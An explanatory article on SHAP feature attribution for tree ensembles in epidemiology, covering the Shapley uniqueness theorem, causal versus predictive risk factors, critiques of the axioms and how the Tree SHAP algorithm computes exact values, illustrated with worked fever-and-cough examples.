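# SHAP attribution for tree ensembles and its use in epidemiology

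## Tree ensembles, risk prediction and the two meanings of "risk factor"

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a statistical model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model gives a 58-year-old man a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, while its average prediction for everyone in the study is 7%. SHAP splits the gap of five percentage points into shares for inputs such as age and blood pressure, with perhaps a negative share for never having smoked. In machine learning, an input is called a *feature*, and its share of a prediction is called an *attribution*. A SHAP value is an attribution calculated with a rule from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players might divide what they earn together. For ensembles of decision trees, a computer can find these values exactly and quickly, which has made them a common way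 to report "risk factors" from health data.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had applied it to single predictions by 2014, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington unified several existing explanation methods under it and named the result SHAP. The rule was slow to compute because it runs over every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), Lundberg and Lee found a faster way to compute it for trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee extended the method to pairs of features and tried it on a US health survey in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). Lundberg, Erion and colleagues added data on kidney disease and hospital procedures in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), and a journal version followed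 in 2020.

### From one tree to thousands

In the late 1970s, researchers at a San Diego hospital recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart attack patients and noted who survived the next 30 days. The statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues reduced these records to a test of at most three questions, as described in the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the cut-offs in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*. A patient whose systolic blood pressure fell below 91 in the first 24 hours is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk. An older patient is at high risk if the heart is beating abnormally fast (sinus tachycardia) and at low risk if it isn't.

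To build a decision tree, a program tries every feature and every cut-off, and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of the group in class j. A group in which half the patients died has an impurity of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and a group in which everyone survived has an impurity of 0. The program then repeats the search inside each new group. Unless stopped, it continues until every end group, or leaf, contains only one class of patient, and by then it is fitting chance patterns in the sample. Breiman's group let the tree grow too large and then pruned it, using a penalty for each leaf.

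Cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time to see who falls ill, suit the same technique. Ramezankhani, Bagherzadeh-Khiabani and colleagues (2017), in *A new look at risk patterns related to coronary heart disease incidence*, grew a tree from 2,805 men in a Tehran cohort with up to 12 years of follow-up. The tree first splits the men at age 46. It then splits the older men at a systolic pressure of 121 mmHg, and those above that pressure at 5.75 mmol/L of non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus the "good" kind). It splits the younger men first on fasting glucose and never on blood pressure. Blood pressure therefore affects the prediction only for older men in this tree, which is an example of an interaction between two variables. Nobody had to specify this interaction in advance, whereas in an ordinary regression the analyst has to add interactions by hand, and ten variables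 make 45 possible pairs.

Waist circumference and past smoking are missing from the tree, though both predicted heart disease in a regression on the same men. Their absence is weak evidence that they are irrelevant. At each step a tree keeps only the best split, so a feature that is always slightly worse than the best one may never appear.

A single tree is also crude, since everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. In Tehran the tree's groups did slightly worse than the regression at ranking new men by risk and slightly better at ranking new women. Ensembles get more out of trees by using many of them. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the participants and with a random choice of features available at each split, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting, which *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) dates to 2001, builds a sum instead:

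F(x) = b + η·f₁(x) + η·f₂(x) + … + η·f_T(x)

Here b is a starting value, each tree f is fitted to the errors left by the sum so far, and η is a small number that limits each tree's contribution. The 2018 mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues had 7,000 trees, each at most three questions deep, with η = 0.001. People can follow the three questions about heart attack patients but not 7,000 trees, so they want attributions to explain the model's predictions.

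Cohort data usually come as a table with one row per person and columns in different units (years, mmHg, yes or no), some with missing values. Tree models handle such data well. In their 2019 comparison, Lundberg and colleagues rescaled the data and filled in missing values for the linear models and neural networks but gave the boosted trees the raw table. The trees were still the most accurate on all three medical datasets. They also ran a simulation in which only age and body mass index determined the outcome. As they made the true relationship less linear, a linear model began to put weight on features that did not affect the outcome. A model that is too simple for its data can therefore mislead about which inputs matter, even if it is easy to interpret.

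The accuracy result is from 2019, and boosted trees have newer competitors now. *TabTune* (2025) still describes them as the standard for tabular data and says neural networks have struggled to beat them consistently. *OmniTabBench* (2026) benchmarks them against foundation models as well, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables.

### The scale of the output

A SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, which in health studies may be a probability, log odds or the logarithm of a relative hazard. For a probability p, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Boosted models of a yes-or-no outcome normally add up their trees in log odds, because a sum of trees can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Studies that record when people fall ill tend to use the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet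 had it. A Cox model, the standard regression for such data, estimates the logarithm of each person's hazard relative to a baseline.

Four of the seven leaves in the Tehran tree for men show how the scales relate. The counts and hazard ratios come from Ramezankhani and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them. The shares are rough because they don't account for men who left the study early.

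| Leaf | Men | Coronary events | Share | Log odds | Hazard ratio | Log hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 or younger, lowest-risk group | 1,279 | 44 | 3.4% | −3.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Over 46, pressure 121 or less | 541 | 75 | 13.9% | −1.83 | 4.28 | 1.45 |
| Over 46, pressure above 121, cholesterol 5.75 or less | 652 | 150 | 23.0% | −1.21 | 7.61 | 2.03 |
| Over 46, pressure above 121, cholesterol above 5.75 | 88 | 36 | 40.9% | −0.37 | 15.49 | 2.74 |

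In the last row, 36 of 88 men had an event, so the odds are 36/52 = 0.69 and the log odds are −0.37. From the third row (lower cholesterol) to the fourth (higher cholesterol), the risk rises by 18 percentage points, the log odds by 0.84 and the log hazard by 0.71, which are three measures of the same difference. The change in percentage points that corresponds to a 0.84 increase in log odds depends on the starting risk. Starting from the 3.4% in the first row, the same increase gives 7.6%, a gain of about four points.

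The 2018 paper by the method's inventors mislabels the output of its Cox model as "log odds" when it is a log hazard. The mistake doesn't change the order of the features, but a reader who converted those values into probabilities would get wrong numbers.

### One person, or the whole dataset

An explanation can be *local*, covering a single prediction, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. The older importance scores for trees are global. One of them, gain, is the total reduction in the model's error from all the splits on a feature, so it can't explain the prediction for a particular patient. SHAP values are local, but analysts use them to rank features globally by averaging the absolute values for each feature over the dataset. The usual bar chart of "top risk factors" shows this average, called the *mean absolute SHAP*.

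Averaging hides how a feature's effects are distributed across people. A feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1, up for some people and down for others, has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.1. So does a feature that shifts one prediction in twenty by 2.0 and leaves the rest unchanged, although a doctor would want to know about the second kind. The 2018 mortality model, which drew on 9,932 Americans with up to 20 years of follow-up, showed a similar pattern. Systolic pressure made a large difference only for the minority in whom it was high, while age mattered for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues therefore called age "the most important risk factor for death".

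### Predicting disease and causing it

*Clarifying questions about “risk factors”* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) separates two meanings of the term. A *predictive risk factor* helps to forecast an outcome, whether or not it helps cause it. A *causal risk factor* is one whose alteration would change the outcome. When age is called a risk factor for death, the term must have the predictive sense, because nobody can lower a patient's age. In a prevention leaflet, it means something to change. Blood pressure is both kinds of risk factor for heart disease. HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, predicts heart disease well, and for decades researchers thought it was a target for treatment too. They concluded that it was only a predictor after a new class of drugs designed around it had failed.

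Some predictors are clearly useless as targets for intervention. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients from two variables, the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. D-dimer indicates a clot but does not cause one. In the regression on the Tehran men, those who took aspirin had a hazard of coronary disease 1.45 times that of men who did not. Aspirin is unlikely to have caused the difference, and doctors had probably recommended it to men whose hearts they were already worried about.

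Conversely, a major cause of a disease can receive no attribution even when the model is accurate and its attributions are correct. If everyone in a community has the same harmful exposure, that exposure cannot help distinguish the sick from the healthy, so no tree will split on it.

Arnold and colleagues go further and advise against ranking the contributions of predictors, since the size and even the sign of each one depends on which others are in the model. This is a sound warning about drawing conclusions about disease, but it seems too strong as a statement about the model, because a model's predictions do depend more on some inputs than others, and the difference can be measured. They also thought that "black box" algorithms might tempt people into causal interpretations less than regression does, because such algorithms don't attach a number to each variable, but SHAP provides that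 number.

Loose wording makes it easy to slip from one sense to the other. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, a review of tuberculosis research, found that 43% of articles had an unclear research question, often because the researchers wrote only that they examined "associations".

### Drawing the causes

Epidemiologists make their causal assumptions explicit with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Arnold and colleagues draw one to study how much chemotherapy raises a cancer patient's risk of a blood clot. Tumour size has an arrow to chemotherapy, because doctors consider it when choosing treatment, and another to clots. Tumour size is a *confounder*, a common cause of the exposure (chemotherapy) and the outcome (clots), and it can make the two correlate even if neither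 affects the other.

A *mediator* lies on the causal path between an exposure and an outcome. Alcohol raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure can cause a stroke, so an analyst who holds blood pressure fixed while studying alcohol leaves part of alcohol's harm out of the estimate. The *total effect* is the whole change in the outcome that the exposure causes, through every path.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed or selecting on it can distort the association between them. Survival to old age is a collider for smoking and lung cancer, because both shorten life. A study of very old people includes only survivors, so its smokers are largely those who escaped lung cancer, and smoking may look harmless in that study.

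The graph also separates observing a value from setting it. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. Suppose that 30% of people smoke, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and that half of the smokers, but nobody else, have yellow fingers. Anyone with yellow fingers is a smoker and has a 10% risk. The risk is 2.6% among people with clean fingers and 3.7% in the whole population. A tree given only finger colour would split on it and predict well. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average, so yellow fingers would receive +6.3 percentage points. Scrubbing everyone's fingers clean would leave the population's risk at 3.7%, because nobody would have stopped smoking. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(cancer | fingers yellow) is 10%, while P(cancer | do(fingers yellow)) is 3.7%, the same as P(cancer | do(fingers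 clean)). A cohort study observes the first kind of quantity, while a randomised trial estimates the second because it sets the exposure.

The 6.3 points are calculated correctly from the tree, and they reflect the fact that people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often, but they are useless for prevention. A large SHAP value for blood pressure, sleep or income in a cohort study can be read in the same three ways: that the model relies on the feature, that the feature is associated with disease in the population, and that changing it would change who falls ill. The question is which of these claims a SHAP value justifies, and what further evidence the others need.

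## What the uniqueness theorem proves

Studies that use SHAP often justify it with a theorem stating that only the Shapley formula can divide a prediction among the features while meeting a few reasonable requirements. The theorem is true once a condition missing from its best-known version is restored. However, it applies to single predictions and does not cover the bar charts of "top risk factors" in health studies.

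### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define an additive attribution as an explanation of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here M is the number of features, zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it isn't, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the output when no feature is known. Six existing explanation methods had this form but differed in how they calculated the φs.

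The Shapley formula chooses them with a *value function*, v(S), which is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the prediction for the person in question. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The result is the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over all M! orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

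Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with two small models of disease risk. Model A outputs 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to Model A's output whenever cough is present. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Output with fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
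| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| Average over everyone | 20 | 25 |
| Average over people with fever | 40 | 45 |
| Average over people with cough | 40 | 50 |

For a person with both symptoms, revealing cough first raises Model A's expected output from 20 to 40, and revealing cough after fever raises the output from 40 to 80. Cough's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 20 and 40, which is 30. Fever's SHAP value is also 30, and together the two values account for the difference between 20 and 80. In Model B, the increases for cough are 25 (from 25 to 50) and 45 (from 45 to 90), so its SHAP value rises to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

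### The properties and the theorem

In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues state three properties for an attribution based on v:

- *Local accuracy*: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, where f(x) is the prediction and φ₀ is v with no features known.
- *Missingness*: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Consistency*: take two models with value functions v and v′. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φ′ᵢ ≥ φᵢ.

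Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, that feature's attribution does not fall. According to the theorem, for a fixed v, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

The theorem adapts a 1985 result in game theory by Young, who also assumed *symmetry*: if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee dropped this assumption as redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows with a counterexample that it is needed. Suppose the features are revealed in one fixed order for every model, instead of averaging over all orders. If fever always comes before cough, fever gets 20 in both models, while cough gets 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B. All three properties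 hold, since the numbers add up correctly, a feature that does nothing would get zero, and cough's share rises when it should. But these are not Shapley values, and they give cough twice the credit of fever in Model A, which treats the two identically. Van Batenburg also found that the weights printed in the 2017 theorem are wrong, so the shares can fail to add up. The formula above has the correct weights.

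With symmetry restored, the proof for two features is short. If Model B is changed so that fever also adds 10, the outputs become 0 with neither symptom, 10 with either one and 100 with both, and the average is 30. The symptoms are now interchangeable, so symmetry and local accuracy require an equal split of the gap of 70, which is 35 each. Cough's contributions are still 25 alone and 45 after fever, so by consistency, applied in both directions, its attribution in the original Model B must also be 35. Local accuracy then leaves 30 for fever.

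### Older scores on the same trees

The usual scores for tree models do worse on this example. Gain, *split count* (the number of splits on a feature) and *permutation importance* (the rise in the model's error after shuffling one column of the data) are all global. The *Saabas method*, which Ando Saabas described in a blog post, explains one prediction. It follows the person down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split.

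The tree for Model A splits on fever and then on cough. For a person with both symptoms, the average output rises from 20 to 40 after the first split and to 80 after the second, so the Saabas method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. The tree for Model B splits on cough first because cough is now the better first split. The average output rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's score is lower in Model B even though Model B relies more on cough than Model A does.

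Gain has the same fault. In Model A, the four outputs (0, 0, 0 and 80) have a mean squared error of 1,200 around their average. The first split, on fever, lowers it to 800, and the splitting on cough removes the rest, so fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800. In Model B, the error starts at 1,425. The first split, on cough, lowers it to 800, and splitting on fever removes the rest, so cough's gain is 625 and fever's is 800.

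Permutation importance correctly rates cough higher in Model B than in Model A. Shuffling the cough column changes the entry for half the people. In Model A, this changes the output only for those with fever, by 80, so the mean squared error rises by ½ × ½ × 80² = 1,600. In Model B, the output changes by 90 for people with fever and by 10 for the rest, so the error rises by 2,050.

| Score | Cough, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model A | Fever, Model B |
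|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, person with both | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Saabas, person with both | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order of features changes when the tree does. Lundberg and colleagues blame its use of a single order, which is not quite accurate, since the fixed order in van Batenburg's counterexample is also single and is consistent. Shapley values avoid the problem by using every order, provided that v itself doesn't depend on the layout of the tree. Lundberg and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no features, the Saabas method and Shapley values agree in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees, because every order then occurs equally often.

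### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the value function v as given. Fever and cough are independent in the example, so the usual ways of averaging over an unknown feature all agree. Features in health data are correlated, so different ways of averaging give different Shapley values. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) calls the values that can be generated for even a single model "far from unique". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice.

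Consistency also concerns one feature across two models, whereas a reader of a bar chart compares two features in one model. Lundberg and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unreliable without consistency. That is a good reason to reject gain, but consistency alone does not make the comparisons reliable, because the fixed order is consistent and still puts cough above fever in Model A.

Within a model, the Shapley formula does guarantee that if feature i adds at least as much as feature j to every set that contains neither, then φᵢ is at least as large as φⱼ. In Model B the only such set is the empty set, to which cough adds 25 and fever adds 20, so cough must rank higher for this person. With 20 features, there are 262,144 such sets for each pair. If blood pressure adds more to some of them and cholesterol adds more to others, the ranking of the two depends on the weights in the formula.

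The theorem concerns signed values, which creates another problem when we move from one person to the whole dataset. In Model A, cough's SHAP value is 30 for people with both symptoms, 10 for those with cough only, −30 for those with fever only and −10 for those with neither. These average to zero, as they do for any feature when the features are independent or v is the conditional expectation. A feature's value therefore can't rise for some people between two models unless it falls for others, so the consistency property can never describe a feature that has become more important for everyone. The mean absolute SHAP avoids this cancellation by dropping the signs. For cough, it rises from 20 in Model A to 25 in Model B, as one would hope.

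It does not always work so well. The next example adds a third symptom, fatigue, and each symptom occurs independently in half the population. In two models, C and D, the output is 0 for anyone without a cough. The table gives the output for people with a cough and the size of cough's SHAP value, which is the same whether or not the person has a cough.

| Other symptoms | Output with cough, Model C | Output with cough, Model D | Size of SHAP value, Model C | Size of SHAP value, Model D |
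|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and fatigue | 12 | 36 | 5 | 9 |
| Fever only | 12 | −12 | 4 | 0 |
| Fatigue only | 12 | −12 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | −12 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | | 3.5 | 3 |

Cough makes at least as large a difference in Model D as in Model C for every person. When only some of the other symptoms are known, its average effect is the same in both models. Yet its mean absolute SHAP falls from 3.5 in Model C to 3 in Model D. For a person in Model D with cough and fever but no fatigue, revealing cough first adds 3, revealing it after fever alone adds 6, revealing it after fatigue alone adds nothing, and revealing it last subtracts 6. With weights of ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, these effects sum to zero before the analyst takes the absolute value. Lundberg and colleagues say that averaging local explanations gives a global measure without the inconsistencies of gain. This is true for the fever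 and cough trees, but mean absolute SHAP is not guaranteed to be consistent in general.

Other global scores stay closer to the theorem. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) proposes that a feature's global importance should equal the expected value of its local importance. Averaging ordinary signed SHAP values would meet this requirement, but it would be useless because every feature would score zero. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) instead calculate signed values for the probability that the model gave to each person's actual outcome, then average them. The resulting scores keep the Shapley axioms and sum to the accuracy that the model gains from using the features, but they measure a different quantity from the one in the usual bar chart.

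### Objections to the axioms

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that rules for sharing a payoff define the importance of a feature. They object in part to additivity, which Shapley's original axioms include in place of consistency. Additivity requires the attributions for a sum of two games to equal the sums of the attributions for each game. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is weak for tree ensembles because a boosted model is a sum of trees, so it is natural to add up attributions tree by tree. Young's version of the theorem also doesn't assume additivity.

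They also consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one has the value 10 and another 0.1. This seems less damaging than they suggest, because the expected product is zero if any one feature is unknown, so all the features are equally necessary. The equal split would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature had the most unusual value, but SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the prediction.

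Redundant features are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the dataset for Model A records fever twice, from two thermometers that always agree. Under the conditional expectation, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues raise cough's attribution from 30 to 33.3 and give each fever reading 13.3. The predictions are unchanged, but cough, which had the same attribution as fever, now looks two and a half times as important as either reading. Cohort datasets contain many near-duplicates, such as body mass index and waist circumference, so a ranking can depend on how many versions of a measurement the researchers included.

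Covert, Lundberg and Lee, two of whom invented SHAP, defend the Shapley value in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) by comparing it with the alternatives. One alternative removes a single feature at a time and records the change. It would give both thermometers zero, since either can replace the other. Another, the Banzhaf value, weights all subsets equally. In the thermometer example, it gives the two fever readings a total of 30, the same as a single reading would get, but it gives cough 35, so the total is 65 when there are only 60 points to explain. Covert, Lundberg and Lee consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it accounts for the whole prediction and still reflects how features work together. They accept that whether it or the Banzhaf value is better may depend on the use. This is a reasonable case for using the Shapley value to divide a total, but it doesn't show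 that importance can be divided.

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no reason why importance should be additive when features interact, and they ask whether a Shapley value ten times as large means that a feature is ten times as important. They also ask why the behaviour of small, inaccurate submodels should count. They are criticising a global version of Shapley values based on prediction error, but their question about submodels also applies to SHAP. The Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight, so with 20 features, a twentieth of the weight for blood pressure goes to what it would add if nothing else were known about the person. They prefer a modified version of the drop in accuracy when a feature is left out, but admit that no measure is perfect and that correlation distorts theirs too.

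Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on logical grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 for everyone except people with a cough and no fever, who get 0. For a person with both symptoms, fever alone guarantees the 1, so cough is irrelevant. But its SHAP value is −0.125, because revealing cough first lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes classifiers in which a decisive feature has a Shapley value of zero.

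According to the 2023 refutation, Štrumbelj and Kononenko promoted the method by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. The paper uses this to answer the objection that the two sides are measuring different things. The theorem guarantees zero only for a feature that changes nothing in any combination of features. Cough changes the expected output when fever is unknown, so its nonzero value is consistent with the axiom but breaks the promise in its everyday sense.

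None of the axioms concerns what would happen if someone changed a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value is +2. This output is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but someone hoping for a higher output might conclude from the positive SHAP value and above-average x that x should increase further.

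## How Tree SHAP computes exact values

With 20 features, the Shapley formula sums over about a million subsets for every prediction. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues described a direct method that follows the formula and a faster one, now called Tree SHAP, that returns the same values without listing the subsets. Both methods go through each tree from the top down, but the direct method does this separately for every subset, while Tree SHAP handles all the subsets in a single pass.

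### One walk for every subset

To find v(S) for one set S of known features, the direct method starts at the top of a tree. At a split on a feature in S, it takes the branch that matches the person's value. At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and weights each one by the share of the training data that went that way. It then multiplies each leaf's value by the weight that reached it and adds up the results to get the *path-dependent expectation*.

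Model A splits on fever and then on cough. Its only nonzero leaf, worth 80, is for people with both symptoms, and half the training data goes each way at every split. For a person who has both symptoms when only cough is known, the walk follows both branches at the fever split, each with weight ½. At the cough splits, it follows the person's value. Half the weight reaches the leaf worth 80 and the other half reaches a leaf worth 0, so v({cough}) = 40.

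Lundberg and colleagues give the running time of this method as O(TL2^M), where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features. The O means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so the number of steps in one walk is roughly proportional to L. The method repeats the walk for each of the 2^M subsets of features in each of the T trees.

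The 2018 mortality model has 14 features and 7,000 trees with at most 8 leaves each. By this count, explaining one person's prediction takes up to 7,000 × 8 × 2^14 steps, or about 900 million, which is slow but feasible. The same calculation would be infeasible for the kidney dataset from the 2019 paper, which had 333 features, because 2^333 is a number with 101 digits.

### All subsets in one walk

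The fast method works because each leaf's part in v(S) is a simple product. Consider the path from the top of the tree to one leaf, and suppose for now that no feature appears on it twice. Each feature j on the path has two numbers:

- zⱼ is the share of the training data that stays on the path at the split on j. It applies when j is unknown.
- oⱼ is 1 if the person's own value stays on the path at that split, and 0 if it leads elsewhere. It applies when j is known.

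The share of the walk that arrives at the leaf is the product of oⱼ over the known features and zⱼ over the unknown ones. Features not on the path don't affect this share. They can also be left out of the Shapley formula, because if all M features are in random order, the ones on the path are in random order among themselves.

If the leaf has the value c and its path contains m features, the leaf therefore adds this amount to the SHAP value of feature i:

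c × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × Π oⱼ × Π zⱼ

The sum runs over the sets S of other features on the path. The first product covers the features in S, and the second covers the remaining features apart from i.

For the leaf worth 80 in Model A, both features have z = ½ and o = 1. Fever's share depends on whether cough is unknown or known, and the two cases have a weight of ½ each:

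80 × (1 − ½) × (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 30

Cough gets 30 by the same calculation. The other leaves are worth 0 and add nothing, so these are the final SHAP values.

A path with many features still has a great many subsets. However, the Shapley weight of a set depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size. These totals have to stay separate. With three features on the path, the weights for sets of 0, 1 and 2 other features are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, and a single grand total could not be weighted correctly afterwards. (Model A hides the problem, since its two weights are equal.)

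Tree SHAP keeps these totals in a short list, which it carries down the tree. Two operations change the list.

EXTEND adds a feature when the walk passes a split. Every set so far gives rise to two new ones. The set without the new feature keeps its size, and its share is multiplied by z. The set with the new feature is one larger, and its share is multiplied by o. EXTEND also adjusts the Shapley weights for the longer path. If the list already covers m features and wₖ is its entry for size k, the new entry is

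wₖ × z × (m + 1 − k)/(m + 2) + wₖ₋₁ × o × k/(m + 2)

UNWIND reverses this and takes a feature out of the list. The order of the features doesn't matter, so UNWIND can remove any of them, including one from the top of the tree. The list changes as follows on the way to the leaf worth 80:

| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
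| EXTEND with cough | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| UNWIND fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | |

The last row contains the weighted totals, over sets of the other features, that are used in the formula for fever's attribution. They add up to ¾, and 80 × (1 − ½) × ¾ is again 30. At every leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature on the path in turn, starting from the full list each time. It adds up the remaining entries, multiplies the sum by c × (oᵢ − zᵢ), and adds the result to that feature's running total.

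Leaves that the person never reaches also contribute. Model B has a leaf worth 10 for people with a cough and no fever. For a person with both symptoms, fever has o = 0 on the path to that leaf, because their fever value sends them down the other branch. Fever's share is 10 × (0 − ½) × ¾ = −3.75, and cough's share is 10 × (1 − ½) × (½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 1.25. The leaf worth 90 gives 33.75 to each. The totals are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, matching the Shapley formula.

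A tree can also split on one feature twice, for example on whether systolic pressure is above 120 and, further down, on whether it is above 140. The list must still hold a single entry for blood pressure, because a person's pressure is either known at both splits or unknown at both. When the walk reaches the second split, the algorithm unwinds the old entry, multiplies its z and o by those from the second split, and extends the list with the combined entry. If half the training data passes the first split and 40% of that half passes the second, z is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For a person with a pressure of 130, o is 1 after the first split and 0 after the second.

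### The cost of the fast method

Let D be the depth of the deepest tree, counted in splits. A leaf has at most D features on its path, and each needs one UNWIND over a list of at most D + 1 entries, so a leaf takes about D² steps. With L leaves in each of T trees, the total is O(TLD²). The EXTEND operations on the way down add only about D steps per node, which doesn't change this bound.

The running time no longer depends on M. The memory, which is O(D² + M), holds one list for each level of the tree and one running total for each feature. By the same rough count, the 14-feature mortality model needs 7,000 × 8 × 9 steps per person, or about 500,000 instead of 900 million.

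In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported that Tree SHAP took 0.08 seconds per prediction for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. The direct method would have needed around 10³⁶ steps. The practical alternative at the time was to estimate Shapley values by running the model on a sample of feature subsets. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that estimates with little random error for the kidney dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they included interactions between pairs of features.

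Sampling is still necessary for models that aren't made of trees, but Tree SHAP can help there too. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit boosted trees to a sample of v(S), calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then correct for the trees' errors. With enough samples, their estimator's average error can be 3.4 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator.

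"Exact" has a limited meaning here. Tree SHAP has no sampling error, but it is exact only for the value function that it uses.

### Using a background dataset

The main alternative is to fill in the unknown features with values from real people. The analyst chooses a background dataset, often a sample of the training data. For each background person, v(S) is the model's prediction for a hybrid with the explained person's values for the features in S and the background person's values for the rest. Averaging these predictions over the background dataset estimates the *marginal expectation*. The 2019 software used the path-dependent walk by default and offered this approach as an option.

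The calculation for one background person is simpler than the one above because every share is 0 or 1. At each leaf, the algorithm sorts the features on the path by whose values stay on it:

- If both people's values stay on the path, the feature makes no difference and drops out.
- If neither person's value does, no hybrid can reach the leaf, and the leaf adds nothing.
- Let a be the number of features for which only the explained person's value stays on the path, and b the number for which only the background person's value does.

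A hybrid reaches the leaf only if all of the a features are known and none of the b features are. The Shapley formula then simplifies to c × (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! for each of the a features and −c × a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! for each of the b features.

In Model A, suppose the explained person has both symptoms. If the background person has neither, a is 2 and b is 0 at the leaf with value 80, so each symptom gets 40. If the background person has only a fever, cough gets all 80. If the background person has only a cough, fever gets all 80. If the background person has both, each symptom gets 0. The four kinds of background people are equally common, so each symptom's average is (40 + 80 + 0 + 0)/4 = 30. The path-dependent walk gave the same answer because the two symptoms are independent.

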